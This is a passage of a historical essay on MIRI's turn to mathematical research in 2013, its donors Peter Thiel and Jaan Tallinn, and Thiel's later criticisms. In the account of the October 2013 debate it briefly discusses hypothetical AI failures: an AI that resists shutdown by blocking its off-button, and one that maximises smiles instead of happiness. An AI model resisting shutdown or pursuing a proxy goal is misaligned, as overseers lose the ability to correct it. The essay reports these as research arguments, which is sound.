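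The result has a large gap, which Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out at the time. It shows that suitable probabilities should exist but not how to compute them, so nobody could use it to write a program. It also covers only what a system can consistently believe about itself, but a machine choosing its successor also needs a rule for making decisions.

The participants hoped to extend the method to set theory. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set, until Bertrand Russell pointed out that the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself only if it didn't. In the probabilistic version, every property would again define a set, and the probability that something belongs to the set would equal the probability that it has the property. Yudkowsky warned that this part was at an even earlier stage and "could easily not work out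 at all".

This was real mathematics, and it was surprising that a week's work produced it. MIRI estimated in *2013 in Review* that it had published roughly as much research on Friendly AI that year as in all its previous years combined, partly because it had published little before.

### The argument of October 2013

Karnofsky still thought MIRI had a bad strategy, and so did two people he often discussed it with. One was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn. The other was Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. All three met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013, and the following January MIRI (2014) released a 62-page transcript, edited for clarity and privacy.

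Yudkowsky thought MIRI should "just go do" the research, because civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem and he didn't expect it to start. He had never had much hope of handing results to some AGI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, because the builders would have had to work with safety in mind from the beginning. He was therefore more interested in finding people to do the research than people who might influence somebody else's project.

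Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would do it, but had several other reasons for changing his mind at the beginning of 2013:

- He expected to learn some things about strategy only by working on the technical problem. One example was how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than one that is merely powerful.
- Technical problems attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He was inviting workshop participants to a reading group on Bostrom's book.
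- Academics paid more attention to technical work.
- CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism were now doing much of the training, strategy and community-building that had once kept the institute busy.

Most of these are reasons for working on something technical and respectable, and they give little support for choosing Löb's theorem in particular. Yudkowsky's case for that choice was modest. He said the Löbian obstacle was not a big obstacle to AI, because a real AI might use an approach in which it never came up, or somebody might find a simple solution. He valued the problem because it was exact enough for other people to work on, and he found such problems extremely difficult to produce. Steinhardt said he had heard this several times and had always taken it to mean that the obstacle was a small but necessary one.

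Donors could easily have made the same mistake. The institute chose the mathematics as a way to begin studying self-modifying machines, partly because mathematicians could start work on it.

#### Proofs or tests

Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that formal proof was the right approach to such a complicated system. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logic-based methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI.

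Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee only for what it covered. If you draw 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents stay the same, you can be fairly confident about the next draw. But a machine that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. His example was an AI that makes people happy 10,000 times because that is its only way to make them smile, then covers the universe with tiny smiling faces once it is powerful enough.

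Amodei and Steinhardt thought this failure implausible, because an AI that could not tell happiness from a smile would have such a crude model of the world that it would break down long before it was dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was trying to do. He also thought mistaken goals were harder to notice than mistaken beliefs, because "reality bites back" against a false belief. An AI that expects things to fall upwards will soon find out that it is wrong, but it cannot discover by experiment that it has the wrong goal.

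This seems right, and it explains why a clever machine could still have bad goals, but it doesn't show that a proof would help. A proof that the machine keeps its goals is no use if the goals were wrong to begin with. Yudkowsky knew this, and guessed that specifying the right goals was 10% of the work and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that it kept those goals as it improved.

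Yudkowsky also wanted proofs for less of the machine than his critics supposed. Amodei asked about a vision system as good as a human's, which Google might build in 10 or 20 years with neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections). Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one in a Friendly AI, as long as it only formed beliefs and made no decisions about rewriting the machine. He wanted rigour at the core, where a single mistake could permanently change the machine's goals.

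But Yudkowsky had misjudged where the field was going. When he suggested that neural networks had lost out to methods people understood better, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks throughout, with no separate core about which anyone could prove such a theorem. Yudkowsky was more accurate when he said that researchers find something that works, try to understand it, and, if that is too hard, give up and use it anyway.

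#### Who should do the work, and when

Karnofsky repeated that much of the work should wait until people had better AI to help with it. He thought the problem was so hard that a small team had practically no chance, and that MIRI should try to turn it into a large academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky feared that AI might improve so quickly that there would be no time to use the better tools. He also couldn't see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

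Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get powerful people to take a dangerous technology seriously, and Amodei mentioned that NASA was already worried about asteroids and space debris. Yudkowsky thought governments could understand dangers of that kind but not the dangers of AI.

Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and Karnofsky thought MIRI should talk more to people who worked on AI. Yudkowsky was sceptical of academics in general. He said people kept inventing theories of Friendly AI without asking, as any computer security expert would, how those theories could fail. The others found this circular, because hardly anyone had worked on Friendly AI seriously, and poor early attempts didn't show that good researchers would do badly if they tried. Karnofsky thought the main problem was that academics were unwilling to choose problems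 by their importance. He expected that once they had some other reason to work on this one, they would criticise each other's ideas as they did in any field.

Amodei and Steinhardt also thought MIRI could describe its problems in English and leave academics to make them exact. Yudkowsky said he had to solve at least half of a problem before he could give it to anyone. They more or less tested this on the spot when he proposed the problem of designing an AI that can rewrite itself but has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

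Steinhardt suggested a program that always halts within 1,000 steps of receiving a certain signal. Yudkowsky said that this described the computer and not the mind running on it, which would build itself another computer without that feature. Steinhardt then suggested an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can but must keep a working shutdown button. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would keep the button and put its hand in the way when someone reached for it. Steinhardt agreed, but thought they should solve other problems first, such as how a machine can reason sensibly about itself as part of the world.

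This partly supported each side. Steinhardt had understood the problem from a description in English, as he had predicted, but he needed several attempts, and by the end he wanted to work on something else.

MIRI's official summary (2014) lists 12 disagreements and no resolutions. Steinhardt wrote the first draft, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed his views so poorly that he wrote his side himself.

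### Whether the patrons asked for it

MIRI's announcements and newsletters from these months do not mention pressure from Thiel or Tallinn, and neither does the October transcript. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since a charity is unlikely to publicize a donor's instructions, and MIRI did not name the advisors it consulted in early 2013. But there is no evidence that either man pushed for the change. Both gave money that year, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014).

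The new direction suited Tallinn, who had told Karnofsky that he wanted tools and had given the work on self-modifying machines as an example. That remark shows only that he preferred such work. Thiel had less obvious reason to want the change. He had praised the institute for its people and helped start its conference, and the change ended the institute's reliance on that conference.

Some smaller donors were much closer to the decision. Bárász, one of the four people at the first workshop, was also one of the eight who funded the matching grant that December. Edwin Evans and Kevin Fischer were also among the eight. MIRI's 2014 return, as copied by Civic Intelligence, lists them as chairman and treasurer of the board, but it doesn't show who was on the board when MIRI settled its strategy, or what any of them thought of it.

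The institute's own history explains most of the change, without reference to its patrons. Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that the shift had been "our goal for roughly a decade", or since about the time Yudkowsky decided to solve friendliness before building anything. Herreshoff had worked on the mathematics with the institute, on and off, since 2007. In early 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that one of their main research questions was how a machine could keep its goal while repeatedly modifying its code. In 2013 the institute took up very little that it had not already been trying to do, but it gave up much of its other work.

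Tallinn may still have contributed to the change indirectly. He was one of the founders of CSER, and MIRI felt able to give up outreach partly because CSER was starting to do it with the prestige of Cambridge behind it. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI again named CSER among the groups it was leaving most outreach to.

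## Who kept paying after the turn to mathematics

Thiel and Tallinn kept giving for two years after the Singularity Institute became MIRI. Then Thiel stopped, and Tallinn began sending much of his money through a grant-making programme. MIRI's income grew anyway, because newer donors gave far more than either of them.

### The drives of 2013 and 2014

In both years MIRI ran a matching drive in the summer and another in the winter. Tallinn helped fund the summer matches, and Thiel funded the winter ones.

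MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013) credits a $200,000 match to Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev. A year later Tallinn, Schwall and Edwin Evans offered to match the same sum, and 116 donors gave enough to use all of it, according to MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014). Neither appeal lists each backer's share.

In the winter of 2013, Thiel offered to add one dollar for each dollar that people gave MIRI by 15 January 2014, and three dollars for each dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had given less than $5,000 in the past and now gave or pledged at least that much. Money from an employer's matching scheme counted towards the $5,000. If someone gave $2,500 and their employer matched it, Thiel would add $15,000 and MIRI would receive $20,000 in total.

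MIRI told donors that it didn't expect to reach Thiel's $250,000 limit without many gifts that qualified for three-to-one matching, but it did reach the limit. The other donors must have given between about $83,000, if Thiel matched every gift three to one, and $250,000, if he matched every gift one to one.

The following winter Thiel offered $250,000 again, with fewer conditions. He pledged $150,000 outright and another $100,000 if other donors matched it, according to a footnote in MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014). This time 83 donors gave enough to use the whole match.

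In 2013, its first year as a mathematical institute, MIRI raised about $1.57 million, leaving out gifts in kind. It counted the year from March to the following February because gifts to a winter drive often arrive late. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. The largest donor was a newcomer, Jed McCaleb, the creator of the payment network Ripple, who gave $525,000 in its currency, XRP, more than Thiel and Tallinn together. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that McCaleb's gift had let the research programme move ahead faster than he had planned.

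In 2014 MIRI raised $1,237,557, a fifth of it from Thiel, who gave $250,000. He had given the same amount around 2010, when the institute was smaller and his gift was about a third of its donations.

MIRI had some evidence that the new direction pleased its larger donors. In early 2014 it asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave. About 35 replied, and about half of them mentioned excitement about the technical research. The survey is weak evidence about people the change had put off, since they were less likely to have given that much in 2013.

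### When Thiel stopped

MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) says that returning donors gave less that year partly because of "Peter Thiel's discontinuation of support in 2015". It gives no reason for his decision.

MIRI's public donor list confirms the date of Thiel's last gift. In November 2021, *Top Contributors* separated donors who had given at least $500 since the start of 2015 from those who had not, and put the Thiel Foundation in the second group. Thiel's last gift was therefore the $250,000 he promised in the winter of 2014. Some of the money may have reached MIRI in January 2015, because the fundraising drive ran until the 10th. But MIRI had switched to accrual accounting, which generally records a gift when the donor commits to it, so the money would probably still have counted toward 2014.

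The foundation still had money. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, lists charitable disbursements of $11.2 million in 2014, $9.4 million in 2015 and $9.7 million in 2016. The gift to MIRI was about 2% of the 2014 figure. The summary gives only yearly totals, so the amounts Thiel gave MIRI come from MIRI's own posts.

In 2014–15, SMU, a university in Texas, used a speaker biography that still described Thiel as funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". The institute had dropped that name in January 2013. Such biographies are often out of date, so this is only weak evidence that he, or whoever wrote it, had not followed the change closely.

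### MIRI's income before and after

Thiel, who had supplied a fifth of MIRI's donations in 2014, stopped giving, but the total still rose by 28% in 2015, to $1,584,109. An anonymous new donor gave $219,000. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, gave $166,943, and at least $137,023 came through Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group, and the Effective Altruism Foundation. Together, these sources gave more than twice what Thiel had been giving.

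MIRI also dropped matching for its 2015 fundraisers. When it announced the summer drive, it acknowledged that matching had worked well in the past but said it would try something new, a series of targets with no match. The drive raised $632,011. The matched drive in the summer of 2014 had raised about $400,000, half of it from the backers. The comparison is not a fair test of matching, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an FLI conference had made AI safety a much more popular cause in the meantime. But MIRI evidently no longer needed a patron's matching offer to run a successful drive.

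After the turn to mathematics, average annual donations rose 71%, from about $809,000 in 2010–2012 to $1,384,000 in 2013–2015, according to ProPublica's figures from the tax returns. Total revenue rose by only 29%, largely because MIRI no longer ran the Singularity Summit. Programme income, which must have been mostly Summit tickets, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013.

Even the figures for donations are hard to compare. Some supporters had bought Summit tickets with money they might otherwise have donated, and some who cared mainly about the classes on clear thinking moved their giving to CFAR when it became a separate organisation. Excluding McCaleb's large gift, donations fell by a fifth between 2012 and 2013 according to the tax returns, but rose by roughly 15% on MIRI's March-to-February count. The turn to mathematics therefore had no clear immediate effect on what other donors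 gave.

The money paid for more researchers. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the beginning of 2014 and six at the end of 2015. One result from 2015 addressed the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a machine has in approving a successor that reasons as it does. In a proof checked by computer, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that they don't keep passing a task down the chain forever. Without that condition, a machine that has to press a button could leave the job to its successor, having proved that the successor will make sure it gets done. The successor could reason in the same way, and no machine would ever press the button. MIRI called the result a partial solution.

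### How to read the donor list

On 30 April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, with $1,627,000, and Tallinn as a recent one, with $1,631,447. The difference is $4,447, less than Tallinn's first cheque. These totals are not a reliable record of exactly how much each man paid.

According to a note above the list of recent contributors, their totals include "matching funds leveraged", meaning money that a gift drew in from somebody else, most obviously an employer's match. MIRI doesn't say whether the phrase also covers a patron's match. If it does, the list might credit the donor who turned $2,500 into $20,000 in 2013 with the full $20,000, while the Thiel Foundation's total includes $15,000 of the same money. Adding up the list would then count that $15,000 twice.

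The note does not appear above the past contributors, so it may not apply to Thiel. His total is plausible without leveraged money. His known gifts come to $975,000, of which he gave $475,000 up to 2012 and $500,000 in the next two years. The remaining $652,000 would have to come from 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012, and from whatever his foundation paid after the Palace of Fine Arts event in 2010. That averages at most $163,000 a year, less than he gave in 2010, 2013 or 2014.

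Tallinn's total has risen more recently. It was $1,085,447 in the version of 13 November 2021 and grew by $546,000 over the next four and a half years.

MIRI's separate ranking of its largest donors does not help establish when Tallinn gave the money. Thiel was still above Tallinn in a copy from November 2024, and by 2026 they had changed places, which would suggest that Tallinn gave it late in the period. But the 2024 page counts 4,488 donors, fewer than the 4,596 on the list of November 2021, so MIRI had probably not updated the ranking since before then. Some of the $546,000 may even be older than 2021, because of the other route by which Tallinn's money reached MIRI.

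### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made grants since 2019, mostly with Tallinn's money. According to Longterm Wiki, between 6 and 12 people assess the applicants in each round, and an algorithm helps turn their judgements into suggested grants, which the participating donors then pay. A grant made this way is weaker evidence of Tallinn's own opinion of MIRI than the cheque he wrote after talking to Yudkowsky in a café.

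Timelines reports that in the first half of 2020 the process led to grants to MIRI of $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from McCaleb and $20,000 from the Fund itself. In the second half Tallinn gave another $543,000. The four grants total $883,000.

An article about MIRI on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective charity, said in July 2022 that the institute had received "nearly $900,000" from the Fund. This is almost certainly the same money, so adding Tallinn's gifts to the Fund's would count $823,000 twice.

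It's also unclear where MIRI's own list counted the grants of 2020, since the Fund did not appear on it in November 2021. Popular Science reported in 2018 that Tallinn had already given more than $600,000. If his 2021 total of $1,085,447 had included the $543,000 grant, only about $542,000 would be left for all his other gifts. So either Popular Science's figure was too high or MIRI had not yet credited him with that grant. His total later rose by about $546,000, which is within $3,000 of the grant. MIRI may have added the grant late, in which case he gave very little of the $546,000 after 2021, but the match could also be a coincidence.

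By April 2026 the Fund had its own entry, at $3,372,000. MIRI is unlikely to have received all of this between 2022 and 2024, because it reported just under $3.4 million in total donations for those years. Some of the money probably dates from 2020 or from 2025 and 2026.

Tallinn gave at most about $5.0 million through both routes, the sum of the two entries. That total assumes that no gift appears in both entries and that he supplied all of the Fund's grants, which he didn't, since McCaleb was already contributing through the same process in 2020. Tallinn's own entry is $1.6 million, so the true figure is probably between $1.6 million and $5.0 million.

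A grant that names MIRI may also be for another organization, in which case it would not help pay for MIRI's own research. AI Impacts, a project that studies how and when AI might develop, has used MIRI as its receiving charity, which takes in money on its behalf. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants, Tallinn gave AI Impacts $112,000 this way in the 2026 round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave it $239,000. Longterm Wiki lists what looks like the same arrangement for the first half of 2020, with Tallinn as the donor.

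### Whether Tallinn concentrated his giving

In 2012 Tallinn helped found CSER at Cambridge, and in 2014 he co-founded FLI in the United States. Like CSER, FLI took on outreach that MIRI was giving up. By 2026 FLI had also given MIRI a total of $412,252, though Tallinn's role as a co-founder doesn't mean the grants were his money.

Tallinn has spread his giving widely. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he has published an overview of his giving for each of those years. Longterm Wiki estimates that he gave more than $51 million in 2024 and more than $150 million over his lifetime. MIRI's share of the lifetime figure is about 1% counting only his own entry, or about 3% counting all of the Fund's money.

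The Fund has spread its money in the same way. It had distributed $141 million by the end of its 2025 round, in which 86% of the money went to AI safety. It has made more than 460 grants. The 2026 round included $1,305,000 for the AI Futures Project, $312,000 from Tallinn for the AI Objectives Institute, and grants of $17,000 and $13,000 for the AISafety Info project.

This fits what he told Karnofsky in 2011 about widening the search for answers. He kept supporting MIRI but never made it his main cause, at least after he began giving on a large scale.

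### The donors who overtook them

MIRI's largest institutional donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of Karnofsky's GiveWell. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, writing that it did so "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". In October 2017 it made a second grant of $3.75 million over three years.

Mathematics helped win that second grant. A reasoner often has to judge how likely a mathematical statement is before working it out, and MIRI wanted the reasoner's probabilities to meet two demands. They should be consistent with known logical relationships, so that if a calculation can't produce both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those answers add up to no more than 100%. They should also follow patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π eventually guesses, without proof, that 8 and 3 are equally common. In 2015 MIRI found a separate method for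 each demand, but they seemed incompatible. Its paper "Logical Induction" (2016) showed how one procedure could meet both demands.

According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy cited a very positive review of this paper by an outstanding machine learning researcher as a reason for the larger grant. Karnofsky had asked for work that an outsider could check, and this reviewer was an outsider. Open Philanthropy had also begun to fund other groups in the field, so a grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of its approach. Further grants of $2.1 million and $7.7 million followed in 2019 and 2020.

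Cryptocurrency made an even larger difference. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave MIRI $763,970 in its 2017 fundraiser and about $4.4 million in 2021, in total more than three times as much as Thiel had given. The Thiel Foundation's 2014 return, published by ProPublica, lists a $100,000 fellowship for Buterin, awarded that May under its programme for people under 20. In May 2021 MIRI announced an anonymous gift of another cryptocurrency, worth $15.6 million, more than nine times the listed total for either Thiel or Tallinn. The donor limited spending from it to $2.5 million a year until 2024.

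Small donors were numerous but gave less of the money than large donors did. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history. More than 300 people gave to the 2017 fundraiser, which raised $2.5 million, but Buterin alone gave nearly a third of it.

| Period | Donations to MIRI | Thiel's share | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76 million | About 33% | Unknown |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | $1.57 million | 16% | 6% |
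| 2014 | $1.24 million | 20% | Part of a shared 16% |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | None | Unknown |
| 2016 to 2024 | $55.0 million | None | At most 3%, or 9% with the Fund |

The percentages for Tallinn in the last row are deliberately too high. They are the total of everything on the April 2026 list, including his earlier gifts and any since 2024, divided by the donations from those nine years alone.

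### From mathematics to public warning

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. The fundraiser that began four days later raised $951,817, but the one in December 2019 raised only $601,120. MIRI listed the secrecy among several possible reasons for the drop, since it made the research harder for donors to judge. In December 2020 MIRI reported slow progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course.

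MIRI later turned to policy work and public warnings about AI. The 2024 copy of its transparency page still described it as "imperative to work toward a theory" of extremely reliable AI designs. By 2026 that sentence was gone, and the website included the line "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence."

The institute covered its spending in this period largely from savings. Donations fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022 and about $596,000 in 2024, which was less than in 2010. Spending never dropped below $5.3 million a year, and net assets fell from $29.6 million to $15.2 million over those three years.

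Tallinn kept giving through the change, though the lists don't show how much he gave each year. He was still an active supporter of MIRI in April 2026, when he told Manifold that he was putting more of his own effort into public awareness.

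## Why Thiel turned away, and whether his account holds up

Peter Thiel made his last known gift to MIRI in the winter of 2014. MIRI reported that he had stopped giving but did not say why, and his complaints about the people he had funded date from 2021 and later. He describes a group that set out to build a superhuman machine and ended up afraid of it, and he has twice dated the change to around 2015. By 2025 he was telling audiences that the Antichrist might be someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky.

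### What Thiel has said since 2013

Thiel sounded fairly friendly while he was still giving. In 2013 he spoke at the first summit of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, according to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). After his book *Zero to One* came out in 2014, someone at a lecture asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, his former PayPal colleague. According to the transcript in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he called himself "super pro-technology in all its forms", but thought AGI would be very strange and would raise political questions more than economic ones, as if aliens had landed. The person who posted the transcript took him to mean that AGI was a long way off.

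Thiel's disappointment began as a complaint about Silicon Valley in general. At the technology conference COSM in 2019, he said it had become "a lot less charismatic in the last five years" and no longer had a story about the future. Mind Matters reported the remark in *Tech Entrepreneur Peter Thiel says Silicon Valley is losing its touch*.

In November 2021 Thiel returned to COSM and complained about the people who had promoted the Singularity. According to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, he said he had been talking to them for 20 years and now "they don't actually want any of this stuff to happen anymore". He was just as disappointed in people who had nothing to do with the institute's research. According to The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* (2021), he said that Musk had stopped talking about AGI and that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was "off to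 Fiji" and not working on it as hard.

A year later Thiel named the institute in "The End of the Future", a talk at a conference on academic freedom, listed for 4 November in the programme from Stanford (2022). He said he had been "involved peripherally" with the Singularity Institute in the 2000s, which understates his role as its largest patron of that decade. As he recalled, its people thought AGI would be the most important technology in history and that they had better make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that they no longer seemed to be working very hard on AGI and had grown more pessimistic. He said the group had turned into a "Burning Man camp", after the festival in the Nevada desert, and that in 15 years it had gone from transhumanist (wanting to use technology to overcome human limits) to Luddite.

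He told the story differently at the Oxford Union in January 2023. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage, in which he said the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and that its message had been that progress needed to go faster, with a little care. He again gave 2015 as the year he noticed that people weren't "pushing the AI thing as fast as before".

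In Thiel's Stanford account, the group was supposed to build a friendly AGI, and it would have let him down by abandoning that work. If it was there to speed things up, as he said at Oxford, it would have let him down merely by becoming more careful.

In November 2023, Thiel warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of the company's staff, according to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. They were at a dinner in Los Angeles. Days later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within a week. The board said that Altman had not been candid with it, so the episode doesn't prove that Thiel was right.

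Thiel has sometimes spoken more favorably of the arguments about AI's dangers than of the people who make them. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the frightening story about AI was the more compelling one, and that effective altruists were "winning the arguments". That October he told the Hoover Institution in an interview that people should take AI's apocalyptic potential seriously. Yet in June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and compared it to the internet in the late 1990s.

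Thiel's harshest statements come from four lectures on the Antichrist that he gave in San Francisco in September 2025. In Christian theology the Antichrist is a deceiver who sets himself up in Christ's place, and in Thiel's version he wins power by promising peace and safety. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which draws on recordings obtained by The Washington Post, reports that Thiel said in the first lecture that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reason (2025) reports that in the second lecture he instead called them "legionnaires of the Antichrist", along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and accused all three of arguing for a world government.

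Thiel gave the lectures again near the Vatican in March 2026 and co-wrote two essays on the theme for the religious journal First Things, according to Fortune (2026). The latest talks were in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) cites recordings obtained by Politico in which Thiel accused effective altruism of having "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He had told Altman much the same about one company three years earlier.

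### His dates and the institute's

Most of what Thiel remembers was true of the institute or its founder at some point, but often not when he says it was.

| What Thiel recalled | When it was true |
|---|---|
| The institute meant to build an AGI | From 2000; its return for 2013 still kept the option open, "as necessary" |
| It wanted the AGI to be friendly | From 2001 at the latest |
| It wanted AI as fast as possible | Yudkowsky's own strategy from 1996 to 2000 |
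| Nobody there was writing an AGI | From about 2009, when it lost interest in OpenCog |
| It had given up hope | Yudkowsky wrote as much in April 2022 |
| It wanted the world to stop building AI | Yudkowsky's best-known call for this dates from March 2023 |

The Stanford version is fairly accurate about the early years. The institute had said it would build the machine, and it had spent over four years working on how to make one safe before Thiel's first offer. The Oxford version describes a strategy that Yudkowsky had given up before he met Thiel.

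Thiel probably got the idea of acceleration from the Singularity Summit, which mixed the institute's worries with the hopes of people who wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. He may also be remembering his own view, since in 2007 he wanted to "hit the accelerator really hard".

His claim about 2015 is the weakest. MIRI was hiring researchers in 2014 and 2015 and doing more research than ever. Its leaders were also still interested in building things. In the October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and others, which Open Philanthropy hosts online, Luke Muehlhauser said he expected some insights to come only "from trying to build the systems". MIRI had no program under construction, but that had been true for about five years by then, and Thiel had given at least $750,000 during that time.

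Thiel's account also applies the word "Luddite" too early. The institute did show some signs of being wary of speed. In 2011 its staff did not want to publish anything that might help others build an unfriendly AI. In June 2013 Yudkowsky went further and asked on LessWrong whether humanity would have a better chance if the economy grew more slowly. He reasoned that work on Friendly AI is harder to divide among many people than ordinary AI research, so a slower world would help the safety side more. Thiel is unlikely to have welcomed this idea, since he regards slow growth as a cause of tyranny and war. But if he read it, it didn't stop him from giving $250,000 that winter and again the next.

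Wondering whether a stagnant economy might be lucky is much milder than asking governments to shut down AI laboratories, which Yudkowsky did in Time magazine in March 2023, after both of Thiel's talks. Thiel deserves some credit for seeing where Yudkowsky was heading when he called the institute Luddite in 2022. But Thiel was describing the institute as it was in 2015, and that description is wrong.

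Thiel's main evidence at both Stanford and Oxford was a post Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests and should try to die with a little more dignity. He played on the April Fools' Day date, but there is no reason to doubt that his pessimism was sincere. Thiel told the Stanford audience that the next step was to hand out Kool-Aid, a reference to the mass poisoning of the Peoples Temple sect in 1978.

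That leaves out what the post recommends. Yudkowsky measures dignity by how much someone's work improves the odds of survival, and he tells readers to keep improving those odds, however low they are, and to avoid desperate schemes. His advice may be bleak, and it may not motivate anyone, but it isn't an instruction to give up. A post from 2022 is also poor evidence of what people believed seven years earlier.

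Thiel's date of 2015 matches the end of his own gifts, so he is probably remembering when he lost interest. It is also close to when he thinks Silicon Valley as a whole lost its charm. At Oxford he spoke of having "reconnected" with people by 2015, which suggests that he had lost touch. The institute ran its last Summit in 2012. Someone who knew the group mainly through a conference full of optimists, and then met its members again three years later in Berkeley, might well notice a change of mood that had been going on for a decade.

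When Thiel spoke of a "Burning Man camp", he may have been talking about the social circle that existed around MIRI by 2015, made up of LessWrong readers and people who had taken classes in clear thinking. This circle was much larger than the handful of people working on logic and decision theory, whom the phrase doesn't fit well.

### Whether the institute misled him

Thiel had plenty of chances to learn what he was paying for, as an advisor and as a speaker at the Summit. By 2012 he was explaining the danger to his own students, so it can't have been new to him in 2015.

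The institute also gave Thiel grounds for his reading. Its tax returns, its 2007 appeal and its choice of Ben Goertzel as director of research all suggested that it meant to build an AGI, and its name suggested that it favoured the Singularity. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile essay in the New Statesman, describes the institute's founding goal as creating a transhuman AI, so Thiel is not alone in seeing it that way.

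Both readings are partly right, but they concern different mistakes. Thiel was right that the institute hoped to build an AGI and that it worried about safety, but he seems to have misjudged which would take priority if they conflicted. He took "build it, and make sure it's friendly" as a plan to build it, while by 2003 or so Yudkowsky meant that nobody should build it until they knew how to make it friendly. As long as building an AGI and learning to make it friendly were both far off, the two men could agree on the sentence without noticing that they understood it differently.

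Watkins divides Yudkowsky's views into three stages: delight at the idea of superhuman intelligence, then hope that people could align it with human values, and lately despair of that. Thiel's account, from transhumanist to Luddite, leaves out the middle stage, when he made all his known gifts.

### Yudkowsky's side

Yudkowsky has said Thiel was a kind of mentor to him. He attributes what went wrong to how companies came to build AI, and very little of it to his colleagues' morale. In a debate covered in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, he called Friendly AI a failed project because today's models are "black boxes" whose inner workings nobody can inspect. He thinks a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone.

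This is at least consistent with what Yudkowsky said when Thiel was a donor. If companies went ahead without first solving the problem of a machine's goals, he could become much gloomier without revising his theory. The blogger who transcribed the Oxford talk wondered whether the change came from "a failure of nerve". Yudkowsky would presumably answer that he lost hope because of the evidence.

He has also moved from research to politics. In September 2025, the day after Thiel's first Antichrist lecture, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called in The Atlantic for an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, with every company stopping at once. So by the time Thiel called him a man who wanted world government to stop science, Yudkowsky really was asking governments to act together, though through a treaty rather than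 a world government, and to stop only one technology.

Thiel exaggerated Bostrom's position in much the same way. At Stanford and Oxford he attacked Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which likens invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may destroy civilisation. Thiel read out four measures from the paper, including extremely effective policing and global governance, as things "you need to do". In the LessWrong discussion of *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, one reader said he had grossly misquoted the paper. Bostrom lists the four measures as possible ways to make the world safer, and he thinks the first two hold only limited promise. He does take the other two, policing and global governance, seriously, so Thiel's alarm is easier to defend than his summary of the paper.

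### How much they really disagree

Thiel's view of AGI is close to Yudkowsky's. At COSM in 2021 he said that the range of possible minds was so large that programmers would be unlikely to hit on a friendly one, and that "the odds are massively against us". He compared this with the argument that the universe seems fine-tuned for life, except that we know we survived that lucky coincidence, while the one we need with AGI is still in the future. A year later at Stanford he added that people would never be able to know whether a superhuman machine was aligned with them, and that the institute had avoided this problem for 20 years.

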